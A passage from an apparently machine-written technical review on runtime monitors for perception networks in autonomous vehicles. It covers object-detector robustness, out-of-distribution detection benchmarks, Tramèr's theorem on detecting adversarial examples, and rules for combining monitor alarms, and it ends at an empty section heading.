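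In their later survey, Ferreira and colleagues recommend comparing the whole system with and without the monitor, in addition to comparing results per image. They suggest measuring the safety gained, the hazard that remains and the availability lost. They also cite evidence that simulated drives reveal safety violations that tests on stored images miss.

A benchmark should publish each monitor's alarms for every image, not just the totals. Two monitors that each catch 60% of errors may catch the same errors, or they may catch all of the errors between them, and readers can't tell which from the totals.

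## Monitoring object detectors and driving systems

The benchmarks in the previous section tested classifiers, which give each image a single label. A vehicle also needs networks with more detailed outputs. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence score. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, and other networks estimate distances.

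Object detectors are harder to monitor than image classifiers. One image can contain a familiar car and an unfamiliar animal, so a monitor can't simply label the whole image as in-distribution or out-of-distribution. If the detector misses an object, it produces no box for that object, so the monitor has no score to compare with a threshold. A box can also move or shrink while its class stays the same, so a robustness check has to define an unchanged prediction by more than its class.

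### When a detection counts as unchanged

The usual measure of agreement between two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If a 40-by-40-pixel box moves 10 pixels sideways, the old and new positions share 1,200 pixels and cover 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6.

With this measure, the robustness radius of a detected box b can be defined as

r(x, b) = min { ‖δ‖ : no box in f(x + δ) has the class of b and an IoU of at least τ with b }

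Here f(x + δ) is the set of boxes the detector returns for the altered image. The shifted box above counts as the same detection with τ = 0.5, but as lost with τ = 0.7. The definition covers boxes that vanish, change class or move too far, but not new boxes that appear where there is no object. Each box in an image now has its own radius. For a segmentation network the definition can apply to each pixel, and for a distance estimate the engineer has to choose a permitted error.

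Certificates are difficult to obtain for object detectors because the output is produced in several steps. The detector proposes many overlapping boxes, discards those with low confidence, and then applies non-maximum suppression, which keeps only the highest-scoring box in each overlapping group. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) point out in *LipSSD* that a certificate has to account for all of these steps.

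*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) extended randomized smoothing to object detectors. Its method, median smoothing, replaces the majority vote over noisy copies of an image with the median of each output value, such as the position of a box's left edge. It uses the median because a few extreme values can move an average any distance. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the image changes by at most ε, the new median must lie between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the values from noisy copies of the original image. When ε is half of σ, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If they lie at pixels 100 and 104, the smoothed edge stays within that range under any such change.

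The method works with any detector and needs no retraining, but Chiang and colleagues ran the detector 2,000 times to produce one smoothed detection. At 10 ms per run, that would take 20 seconds.

Formal verification is still limited to small cases. Lébé and colleagues cite one method that bounds the worst-case IoU for single-object detectors and another that certifies a modified runway detector on crops of 128 by 128 pixels. For segmentation, they cite Massena and colleagues, who obtain certificates from a small Lipschitz constant. Each pixel has its own class scores, so the formula for classifiers applies to each pixel and still needs only one forward pass.

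LipSSD itself offers no certificate. Lébé and colleagues limited the Lipschitz constant of most layers but left the final layer that computes the boxes unconstrained. They measured performance with mAP@50, which combines precision and recall over all classes and counts a box as correct if its IoU is 0.5 or more. When they applied the design to another detector, FCOS, the score on KITTI street scenes fell from 78.7 to 74.7 on ordinary images but rose from 35.1 to 69.0 under an attack on the classes. On runway images, under an attack on the box positions, the ordinary detector scored 2.2 and the constrained one 37.4. A small Lipschitz constant therefore makes a detector more stable, but it gives a monitor no way to identify unreliable boxes.

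### One verdict per image or per object

Novelty detectors are easier to adapt. *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2022) uses the Gaussian intervals described earlier to monitor PolyYOLO, a detector trained on the Cityscapes street scenes. The original monitor kept separate intervals for each class. This makes little sense when an image contains both a car and a pedestrian, because the pedestrian affects only a few units, which vary with the pedestrian's position. Hashemi and colleagues therefore ignored the classes and computed one interval per unit from 500 training images.

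To set the threshold, they counted the units outside their intervals for each of 100 further images. The monitor raises an alarm when fewer than about 5% of those images have a count at least as high as the new one. The results below are for the last hidden layer, with 100 images in each row:

| Images | Alarms |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Cityscapes images | 3 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.02 | 7 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.04 | 91 |
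| Weakest FGSM attack | 65 |
| Strongest FGSM attack | 100 |
| KITTI | 100 |
| A2D2 (another driving dataset) | 100 |

The perfect score on KITTI is less useful than it looks, because the test did not measure whether PolyYOLO failed on those images, which also show a German city from a moving car. If PolyYOLO still found the cars, the monitor would have raised a false alarm for every correct result. Under the weakest noise, the monitor missed failures instead. It flagged only 7 images, even though PolyYOLO detected far fewer objects overall while still finding large ones.

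A monitor that produces one result per image also cannot show which bounding box is wrong. *BAM* (2024) applies the box monitor described earlier to the feature vector of each detected object, so it can reject the animal and keep the car. Schotschneider and colleagues report that it performed well with the Faster R-CNN detector on KITTI and the driving-image dataset BDD100K, and added little computation.

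Other monitors check whether the detections make sense together. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) records which labels occurred in each region of the training images and compares new detections with that record. It also checks detections for consistency with the algorithm that tracks objects from frame to frame. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a method by Klingner and colleagues for networks that estimate both depth and a segmentation mask. The method compares edges in the image, the depth map and the mask, and treats a mismatch as a sign of an attack.

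### Errors in the test sets

Per-object monitors should be tested on images without familiar objects, but the most common test sets contain some. Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, examined 1,852 supposedly novel images from the OpenImages collection. They used a detector that recognises more than 500 classes and found familiar objects, such as cars, in 104 of the images. These objects made up about 13% of the tested networks' detections in the set. When a monitor correctly accepted one of them, the benchmark counted it as a miss.

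Removing the affected images lowered the miss rate by 9.9 percentage points for a network trained on PASCAL-VOC (everyday photographs) and by 5.6 points for one trained on BDD100K. Both figures use a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar detections.

Among the familiar test images, about 17% of those from BDD100K and 9% of those from PASCAL-VOC contain unlabelled novel objects. If the network mistakes a camel for a known class and the monitor correctly rejects it, the benchmark counts the rejection as a false alarm. Keeping false alarms at 5% then requires a more lenient threshold, which lets more novel objects through.

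Unusual members of a known class, such as birds with rare shapes, have the same effect. The table shows the miss rates on a YOLO detector trained on PASCAL-VOC, before and after Wu and colleagues removed these outliers:

| Monitor | All familiar objects | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax value | 72% | 68% |
| Energy | 93% | 93% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 85% | 84% |
| Boxes (BAM) | 53% | 45% |
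| Nearest neighbours | 54% | 45% |

The left-hand column better indicates how a monitor would perform on a vehicle, because a vehicle will encounter unusual birds and cannot exclude them from its input. Even the best monitors accepted about half of the novel objects, so errors in the test data explain only part of the monitors' poor performance.

Wu and colleagues then changed the detector itself. They collected about 2,000 images of objects that resemble the known classes without belonging to them, and trained the network to treat these objects as background. The table counts the boxes that the network still drew on two corrected sets of 1,000 novel images each, where the ideal number is zero:

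| Training data and novel images | Original | With nearest neighbours | Retrained | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, near | 701 | 363 | 133 | 80 |
| BDD100K, far | 666 | 371 | 85 | 47 |
| PASCAL-VOC, near | 946 | 443 | 326 | 134 |
| PASCAL-VOC, far | 440 | 174 | 131 | 60 |

Retraining removed more false detections than the monitor did, but it lowered accuracy on the BDD100K classes by about one percentage point. For a vehicle, however, missing an object can be more dangerous than mislabeling it. A detector that labels a deer as a horse still reports an obstacle. If it treats the deer as background, it produces no box for a per-object monitor to check, and the planner would need data from another sensor to avoid the deer.

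### Objects that the detector misses

Lidar detectors, which find objects in a cloud of laser reflections, often miss objects that are hidden or return few points. Monitors for such misses learn from past failures instead of measuring how unfamiliar the input is. In earlier work with the detectors PointPillars and CenterPoint, Yatbaz and colleagues found that features from early layers predicted errors better than features from the final layers, probably because early layers keep more spatial detail.

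Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, extended this approach to several frames. TRIM works as follows:

1. For each channel of two early and middle layers of CenterPoint, compute the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles over the whole scene. This gives 1,920 numbers per frame.
2. Pass the numbers from the last four frames to a small network.
3. Train that network to predict whether CenterPoint has missed a road user in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide in front of the car.

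The test used 6,019 frames from nuScenes, a driving dataset with two labelled frames per second. CenterPoint missed at least one road user in 918 of them.

| Monitor | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence score | 0.44 | 96% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.62 | 87% |
| Trained monitor, one frame | 0.69 | 82% |
| Trained monitor, four frames | 0.70 | 76% |

Confidence did worse than chance, probably because crowded scenes contain more objects to miss and more objects that the detector finds with high confidence.

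TRIM is better but still far from usable alone. When it detects 80% of the bad frames, it also wrongly flags 50% of the good ones. On this test set, it would catch about 734 of the 918 bad frames and wrongly flag about 2,560 good ones, so fewer than one in four alarms would be real. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement to other evidence. It does run quickly, as the statistics take less than 1 ms on a GPU and the small network takes 0.16 ms on a processor.

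Using earlier frames raised the AUROC by only 0.018, less than the 0.032 difference between the validation and test scenes. The monitor also predicted misses half a second ahead about as well as current ones, but this may only be because an object missed now is usually still missed half a second later.

### Pretrained vision models as monitors

A monitor that reads the detector's own layers may fail on the same inputs as the detector. Large vision models trained on broad collections of images offer a separate source of evidence. They turn each image into a feature vector, called an embedding, and similar scenes have embeddings that lie close together.

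*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) builds monitors from distances between image embeddings. An engineer supplies reference images of a situation, and an encoder such as CLIP or DINOv2 converts these and the current camera image into embeddings. The situation counts as present when the distance from the current embedding to the nearest reference is below a threshold. Operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" then combine these tests over time.

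In one example, a robot's gripper must never grasp an object. The reference images show the object ungrasped, and the alarm threshold is a distance of 0.409. The distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the monitor raises an alarm at the fourth, when the gripper grasps the object. Kapoor and colleagues report close agreement with the robot's true state in manipulation tasks, but these are much more controlled than a road. The method also recognises only situations that someone has supplied as references. Because it takes no data from the robot's own perception network, it cannot detect when that network misjudges an ordinary scene.

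*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, to repaint the contents of each bounding box as the class that the detector predicted. The method then looks for inconsistencies with the original. A deer labelled as a horse should change more than a real horse. Image generators usually need many passes per image, so speed is a likely obstacle on a vehicle.

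### Predicting crashes in simulation

An error in one frame is often harmless. At 50 km/h and 20 frames per second, a car moves only 0.7 m between frames, so missing a pedestrian in a single frame usually makes little difference. A crash can also develop when no single input looks unusual, because small errors build up between perception, prediction and planning. A closed-loop test covers both cases by running the system in a simulator, where each decision affects what the sensors record next, and measuring whether the monitor warns before a crash or lane departure.

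SelfOracle (Stocco et al., 2020), an early example, predicts misbehaviour when the reconstruction error on the sensor input is large. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) argue in *EvoEye* that such signals cover only part of a driving system. Their monitor uses the messages exchanged between perception, prediction, planning and control over the last five frames (a quarter of a second) to estimate the risk of a crash within three seconds.

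They tested it on Apollo, an open-source driving system from Baidu, in the CARLA simulator. One scenario has cars cutting in on a motorway, and the other is a junction with crossing traffic. They set thresholds on validation drives to give false alarms on 5% or 1% of safe frames, and counted a drive as flagged after either one alarm or three in a row. The published precision and recall work out at these numbers of drives:

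| Scenario | Target per frame | Alarms in a row | Crashes flagged | Safe drives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 5% | 1 | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 |
| Motorway | 5% | 3 | 25 of 25 | 39 of 50 |
| Motorway | 1% | 1 | 21 of 25 | 30 of 50 |
| Motorway | 1% | 3 | 16 of 25 | 19 of 50 |
| Junction | 5% | 1 | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |
| Junction | 5% | 3 | 91 of 99 | 18 of 33 |
| Junction | 1% | 1 | 64 of 99 | 4 of 33 |
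| Junction | 1% | 3 | 55 of 99 | 2 of 33 |

EvoEye caught every motorway crash, but the same settings also flagged most of the safe drives. The alternatives did worse. A monitor modelled on SelfOracle, but given the same messages as EvoEye, flagged 24 of the 25 motorway crashes and all 50 safe drives. A rule based on the time to collision flagged every drive at the junction. Cheng and colleagues did not test Monte Carlo dropout or a deep ensemble.

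The motorway results also show that false alarms cluster, which limits the benefit of waiting for repeated alarms. The test drives averaged about 430 frames, and at the 5% setting the monitor raised an alarm on about 7% of safe frames. If these alarms were independent, three in a row would occur on about 13% of drives. They occurred on 78% of safe drives, because neighbouring frames look alike and a false alarm on one tends to be followed by a false alarm on the next. Waiting for two more frames also delays the alarm by 0.1 seconds.

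A monitor can instead also take earlier frames as input, which does not delay the alarm. Extending the input from one frame to five raised EvoEye's per-frame F1 score from 22.5% to 30.1% on the motorway and from 63.8% to 67.8% at the junction. Seven frames did slightly worse than five in both scenarios.

On the motorway, the median warning came 4.2 seconds before the crash. At the junction, it came 2.8 seconds before, compared with 1.1 seconds for the time-to-collision rule. More than half of the first warnings on the motorway came before the three-second window in which frames count as dangerous. Some of these may have been false alarms on drives that happened to end in a crash.

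More simulated driving improved the EvoEye monitor only when the scenarios targeted its errors. After six hours of finding scenarios in which its predictions were wrong and training on them, EvoEye recognised 56% of the dangerous motorway frames at the 5% setting, up from 49%. Six hours of randomly chosen scenarios reduced the figure to 43%.

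## Testing whether one kind of monitor can replace another

None of the benchmarks above ran a robustness check alongside novelty detectors, so the evidence on whether one can replace the other comes from studies that try one kind of monitor on the other kind's task. Some researchers use distance to a decision boundary to detect novelty, and others use novelty or uncertainty scores to detect adversarial examples.

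### Boundary distance as a novelty score

Liu and Qin (2024), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, expected networks to classify familiar inputs more decisively, so that the feature vectors of those inputs would lie further from the decision boundaries. Their detector, fDBD, averages a feature vector's distances from the boundaries with the rival classes, divides that average by the vector's distance from the training mean, and raises an alarm when the result is low.

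Suppose the points in the earlier two-dimensional example are feature vectors. There is only one rival class, the boundary is the line x₁ = 0, and the training mean is (0, 0).

| Feature vector | Novel? | Distance to boundary | Distance from mean | fDBD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) | no | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| (0.2, 0) | no | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| (6, 8) | yes | 6 | 10 | 0.6 |
| (0.2, 8) | yes | 0.2 | 8.0 | 0.025 |
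| (12, 0) | yes | 12 | 12 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.7, fDBD flags (6, 8), which both the radius test and the confidence monitor accepted. But it gives (0.2, 0) the highest possible score although that point lies close to the boundary, so it cannot serve as a robustness check here. It also misses (12, 0), which is far from the training data but in the direction of a known class. The same threshold flags about 24% of ordinary points, because ordinary and novel points are hard to separate with only two features.

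Liu and Qin explain the score with a model of the feature space in which each class forms a round Gaussian cluster, the cluster centres are spread evenly around the overall mean, and novel vectors fall outside the dense part of every cluster. They prove that, among vectors at the same moderate distance from the overall mean, familiar ones are on average further from the nearest boundary. A vector that moves away from a cluster centre while keeping its distance from the mean gets closer to a boundary.

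The comparison has to be at equal distance from the mean because boundary distances grow in proportion as a vector moves outwards. A novel vector far from the mean can therefore be as far from the boundaries as a familiar one closer in. Dividing by the distance from the mean corrects for this. The table shows the AUROC of each ingredient on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

| Novel images | Average boundary distance alone | Distance from mean alone | fDBD |
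|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and animals | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Scenes (SUN) | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Scenes (Places) | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Textures | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.92 |

Averaged over these four sets, fDBD reached 0.89, compared with 0.85 for nearest neighbours and 0.82 for the highest softmax value. On CIFAR-10 it matched nearest neighbours at 0.94 and added no measurable time to the classifier's 0.53 ms per image. In the ImageNet test, however, fDBD accepted 51% of novel images at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. Adding Scale, which adjusts the activations first, reduced this to 21%, but the energy score with Scale did just as well without using boundary distances.

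The score also detected novel inputs better when it used all the rival classes than when it used only the nearest boundary. A robustness check depends only on the nearest boundary, so the version of the score closest to a robustness measurement was the weaker novelty detector.

### Counterfactual distance

A counterfactual is the closest altered version of an input that receives a chosen different prediction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) finds a counterfactual for each other class, averages their distances from the input, and divides that average by the input's distance from the training mean, as fDBD does. The paper defines one version for images and another for feature vectors.

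In the image version, the distance to the nearest exact counterfactual is the robustness radius. This version would most directly test whether robustness measurements can detect novelty, but searching among images is slow, and all the benchmark results come from feature vectors. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio report that feature vectors also separated familiar inputs from novel ones better than images did.

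They tried two search methods, NICE and NNCE, on ResNet-18 networks. The last column gives the share of novel images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones:

| Familiar images | Monitor | AUROC | Novel images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | fDBD | 0.932 | 24% |
| CIFAR-10 | Counterfactual distance, NICE | 0.935 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | Counterfactual distance, NNCE | 0.913 | 29% |
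| CIFAR-100 | fDBD | 0.820 | 51% |
| CIFAR-100 | Counterfactual distance, NICE | 0.953 | 22% |
| CIFAR-100 | Counterfactual distance, NNCE | 0.971 | 14% |

Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio credit the improvement to a more precise distance. Greater precision is unlikely to explain the large gain on CIFAR-100, because the last layer is linear and Liu and Qin found that their formula was already within 1.5% of the true distance. Both search methods rely on nearest neighbours, so their distances probably also reflect where the training examples lie. Some of the gain may come from comparing inputs with the training data, as a nearest-neighbour detector does.

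The CIFAR-100 result also needs repeating by another group. All eight competing monitors did worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, while counterfactual distance did better with both search methods.

### Novel inputs that boundary distance misses

A score computed from feature vectors cannot detect novelty the network has not learned to represent. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, then tested it on dogs. Training had never required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and the feature vectors of the two classes overlapped heavily. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. The same overlap affects any boundary distance computed from these vectors.

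To estimate how much detectors could improve, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the feature vectors of both familiar and novel images. Even with examples of both, the classifier could not fully separate the harder novel images from ImageNet images. They treat the remaining errors as unavoidable for feature-based methods, although a more flexible classifier might remove some of them.

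The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average when it used only the directions in feature space that best separated one set of novel images. But the directions that worked for one set made detection worse on others, so an engineer who doesn't know what kind of novelty a vehicle will meet cannot choose them in advance.

Near-novel images in general pose a similar problem because, as Liu, Wu and colleagues note, their feature vectors tend to stay close to those of the training data.

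The fDBD score behaves differently on extremely enlarged inputs, such as those that Hein and colleagues studied. The feature vector eventually moves along a straight line, so its distances to the decision boundaries and its distance from the mean grow in proportion. The score then levels off at a value that depends only on the direction. This is better than a confidence that climbs to 1, but an input that moves towards a known class, like (12, 0), still passes.

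### Why novelty monitors overlook small changes

The opposite substitution would use a novelty or uncertainty monitor to find predictions that a small input change can alter. In the two-dimensional example, moving the point (0.2, 0) to (−0.2, 0) changes the predicted class. Both points are 1.3 from the nearest class centre, so no threshold on that distance can accept one and reject the other.

Disagreement in the two-member ensemble is zero at both points. Total entropy is high at both, so a monitor based on it would raise an alarm. But that works only because this classifier's confidence falls smoothly near the boundary. A real network can be more confident on an attacked image than on the original.

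Monitoring an inner layer doesn't necessarily help. A small change in the image can move its feature vector into the wrong class's region, close to familiar examples of that class, so a detector may not flag it.

Making the novelty detector more robust does not solve this problem. Karunanayake and colleagues define a robust OOD detector as one whose answer stays correct under every change to the image up to a size ε. A detector that met this definition perfectly would accept a familiar image and every altered version within that limit, including all the adversarial examples that the classifier gets wrong.

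### Novelty detectors under attack

Existing detectors are often far from robust. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, altered images to make familiar ones look novel or novel ones look familiar. The table, in which ROSS is their own defence, shows the AUROC on CIFAR-10, averaged over several collections of novel images.

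| Largest change per pixel | Monitor | Familiar made to look novel | Novel made to look familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Highest softmax value | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 2/255 | fDBD | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 2/255 | fDBD with ROSS | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 8/255 | Highest softmax value | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 8/255 | fDBD | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 8/255 | fDBD with ROSS | 0.59 | 0.59 |

At 8/255, the unprotected detectors mostly rank novel images as more familiar than familiar ones. ROSS prevents this reversal but is not much better than chance.

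ROSS works as follows:

1. Make 25 copies of the image with random noise, and compute a novelty score for each, where a high score means familiar.
2. Take the median score and the median absolute deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around it.
3. If the median is above the lowest 5% of medians for familiar validation images, add a bonus that grows as the spread shrinks.

The spread is a rough measure of local stability, so the experiments also show how well stability alone detects novelty. On unaltered images, using a score called GEN, the spread had an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.84 for the median and 0.85 for the full method. The spread did especially badly on textures, at 0.61. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio suggest that the network hardly responds to some very unfamiliar images, so the scores for those images stay stable.

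The extra robustness requires 25 passes through the network, which take about as long as Monte Carlo dropout with 25 passes. The alterations in the main comparison also targeted the underlying novelty scores, so the results may be too favourable to ROSS. Detectors that worked on known attacks have failed against attackers who knew about the detectors.

### Certified novelty detection

A certificate for a novelty detector limits how familiar any slightly altered version of a novel image can appear. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) presents GOOD, a classifier trained to keep its confidence low on each novel training image and all slightly altered versions of it. The guarantees also extended to sets of novel images not used in training. The paper reports almost no loss of accuracy, but in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution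 Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) found that their retrained versions of GOOD classified about 87% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95% for an ordinary network.

Meinke and colleagues avoid this loss in their own system, ProoD, by adding a small second network that estimates the probability s(x) that an image is familiar. The combined probability of class y is

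p(y | x) = s(x) × q(y | x) + (1 − s(x)) / K

where q is the classifier's own output and K is the number of classes. If s(x) is near zero, every class gets a probability of about 1/K, however confident the classifier is. The certificate therefore has to cover only the small network. With ten classes, if s stays below 0.2 throughout a neighbourhood, the combined confidence there cannot exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28.

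The guaranteed AUROC is a lower limit on the result when every novel test image undergoes the worst possible change of up to 0.01 per pixel, or about 2.5 steps on the 255-step scale:

| Familiar images | Novel images | AUROC, unaltered | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.983 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.915 | 0.197 |
| Nine kinds of animals (ImageNet) | Flowers | 0.969 | 0.575 |
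| Nine kinds of animals (ImageNet) | Aircraft | 0.998 | 0.674 |

These guarantees are useful even though they look weak, because an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's score on house numbers fell from 0.938 to 0.003 under attack. ProoD matched the ordinary network's accuracy. Its confidence also provably falls towards 1/K as inputs move extremely far from the training data, which prevents the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues described.

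A vehicle's developer can use only part of this guarantee. A monitor needs a threshold for accepting images, and Meinke and colleagues found that when it is set to accept 95% of familiar images, no current method gives a useful guarantee on the share of altered novel images that are also accepted. ProoD also offers no protection against changes to familiar images, so it cannot replace a robustness check.

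DISTRO, the method in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023), covers both familiar and novel inputs. It uses a diffusion model to remove noise and can provide certificates for standard OOD detectors. However, *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) concluded that the certified detectors of the time could not compete with adversarially trained ones at input changes of 8/255.

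### Tramèr's theorem

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves a limit on how much easier it can be to detect adversarial examples than to classify them correctly, even though a monitor only has to flag that something is wrong. In the theorem, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it classifies x correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε.

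Any such detector yields a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered image x′, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x′. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x′, search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and use that image's label.

To prove this, suppose x′ is within ε/2 of the original x. The search will find at least one accepted image, because x itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of x′ and therefore within ε of x. The detector is robust on x, so every image it accepts within ε of x has the correct label.

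The same argument explains why an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. The classifier is impractical because it has to search an enormous number of images, but it needs no further training data.

A second theorem shows the converse, that a classifier robust at distance ε/2 yields a detector robust at distance ε. The detector rejects an input whenever another image within ε/2 receives a different prediction, so it is a robustness check with a threshold of ε/2.

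In the two-dimensional example with a threshold of 0.5, a change of size 1 can move the point (0.6, 0) to (−0.4, 0), where the classifier gets it wrong. But the new point is only 0.4 from the boundary, so the check raises an alarm. In practice, a certificate can replace the search for a different prediction.

### Detection claims that imply too much

Engineers can use the theorem to judge published claims. Tramèr reviewed 14 detectors and compared the robustness claimed for each at distance ε with that of the best known classifiers at ε/2. Twelve of the claims implied a classifier far more robust than the state of the art.

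One of the 12 is a 2018 detector by Lee and colleagues that uses Mahalanobis distance to look for both novel inputs and attacks. The claimed results amount to at least 81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 20/255. By the theorem, these results imply that a classifier exists with the same accuracy at 10/255, where the best known classifier reached 59%. Most of the 14 evaluations used only fixed attacks, which can make a detector look more robust than it is.

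This comparison doesn't disprove the claims, since a classifier with unlimited computing time might be more robust than any practical one. Tramèr considers this unlikely because known robust classifiers seem to be limited by training data, not computation. Certified results also fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

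The theorem covers only altered versions of familiar images that the detector classifies correctly before alteration. It does not limit how well a monitor can find natural errors, because an image the network already gets wrong counts as a failure before any change. It also does not cover novelty, because an image from a new class has no correct label among the outputs. A good novelty detector is therefore compatible with the theorem, but a claim that it also catches every small attack needs the same evidence as a claim that a classifier is robust.

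### The cost of rejecting altered inputs

Tramèr's definition of robustness counts rejecting any altered image as a success, however small the change. On a vehicle, rejecting a slightly altered "limit 60" sign may force a person to take over. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) tested a method called CCAT on handwritten digits. CCAT rejected only 1.82% of unaltered images and reached 75.5% robust accuracy with rejection for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. But for 99.3% of the test images, some change of at most 0.02 made CCAT reject the image, so an attacker could disable the system without causing any misclassification.

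Chen and colleagues propose penalizing rejection less as the change to the input grows. In one version, rejecting an input after a change of size r has a loss of 1 − r/ε, where a misclassification has a loss of 1. With ε = 0.4, the loss for rejection is 0.95 after a change of 0.02 and 0.25 after a change of 0.3.

They also analysed a robustness check for two classes that rejects every input within δε of the decision boundary. If rejecting changes of up to αε counts as an error, the error rate is at most that of the original classifier under attacks of size

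max { (α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε }

When α = 0, the best choice is δ = 1/2, which gives ε/2, as in Tramèr's second theorem. When α = 1/2, the best choice is δ = 1/4, and the classifier itself must withstand changes of up to 3ε/4. The less an application can tolerate rejecting small changes, the narrower the rejected band should be and the more robust the classifier must be.

The proposed method, CPR, combines adversarial training with a check that the prediction stays the same when the input changes slightly. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the combined loss from misclassifications and rejections by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods, including under attacks not used in training.

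## Combining monitors and setting their thresholds

Robustness checks and novelty monitors cannot reliably do each other's job, so a vehicle that will meet both near-boundary and novel inputs needs one of each. The engineer then has to turn several alarms into one decision without stopping the vehicle every few minutes. This takes four steps:

1. List the failures that the monitors have to cover.
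2. Test every monitor on the same errors and record its result for each image.
3. Choose a rule that combines the separate alarms.
4. Divide the permitted false alarms among the monitors.

### Overlap between monitors

For a sign reader, the list might include ordinary signs near a decision boundary, unknown kinds of sign, familiar signs in fog, attacked signs, and ordinary signs that the network misreads with confidence. The last is easy to forget because neither kind of monitor is designed to catch it. In the two-dimensional example, both tests missed about a third of the errors because the inputs were too far past the boundary for the radius test and too ordinary for the novelty test. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers every risk. Even two monitors can leave a gap that only a second sensor or a better network can close.

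Testing the monitors on the same errors lets the engineer measure their overlap. Suppose monitor A catches 75 of 100 errors and monitor B catches 60. If they have 45 in common, together they miss 10 errors. If A catches everything that B does, they miss 25 and B adds nothing. If they have only 35 in common, they miss none.

Multiplying monitors' miss rates can underestimate the share of errors they all miss when some errors are hard for every monitor. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each of two monitors misses 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. Each monitor's overall miss rate is 42.5%, and multiplying the two rates gives 18%. But both monitors miss 32% of the errors, even if their misses are independent within each half.

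Two monitors that specialise in different errors can have a lower combined miss rate than the product of their individual miss rates. Suppose one monitor misses 10% of one half of the errors and 80% of the other half, and the second monitor does the reverse. Each misses 45% overall, and multiplying those rates gives about 20%. But if their misses are independent within each half, only 8% of the errors escape both.

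### Any alarm or all alarms

The simplest rules raise a combined alarm if any monitor fires, or only if all of them do. Suppose monitor A has a false alarm rate of 3% and a miss rate of 25%, and monitor B has rates of 5% and 40%:

| Rule | False alarms, if independent | False alarms, possible range | Misses, if independent | Misses, possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any monitor fires | 7.85% | 5–8% | 10% | 0–25% |
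| All monitors fire | 0.15% | 0–3% | 55% | 40–65% |

Under the "any" rule, a correct prediction passes only if both monitors accept it. The false alarm rate is therefore 1 − 0.97 × 0.95 = 7.85% if the monitors' false alarms are independent, 5% if all of A's coincide with B's, and 8% if none do. An error goes undetected only if both monitors miss it, which happens for 0.25 × 0.40 = 10% of errors if the misses are independent. The "all" rule produces fewer false alarms but misses more errors.

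Even a low false alarm rate per frame produces many false alarms on a vehicle. At ten frames a second, a camera records 36,000 frames an hour. If the network handles nearly all of them correctly, a false alarm rate of 3% means about 1,080 false alarms an hour, and 7.85% means about 2,830. The 0.125% that Cheng achieved on the laboratory race track would still mean 45. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would require a rate of about 0.003% per frame.

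### Both rules tested on robots

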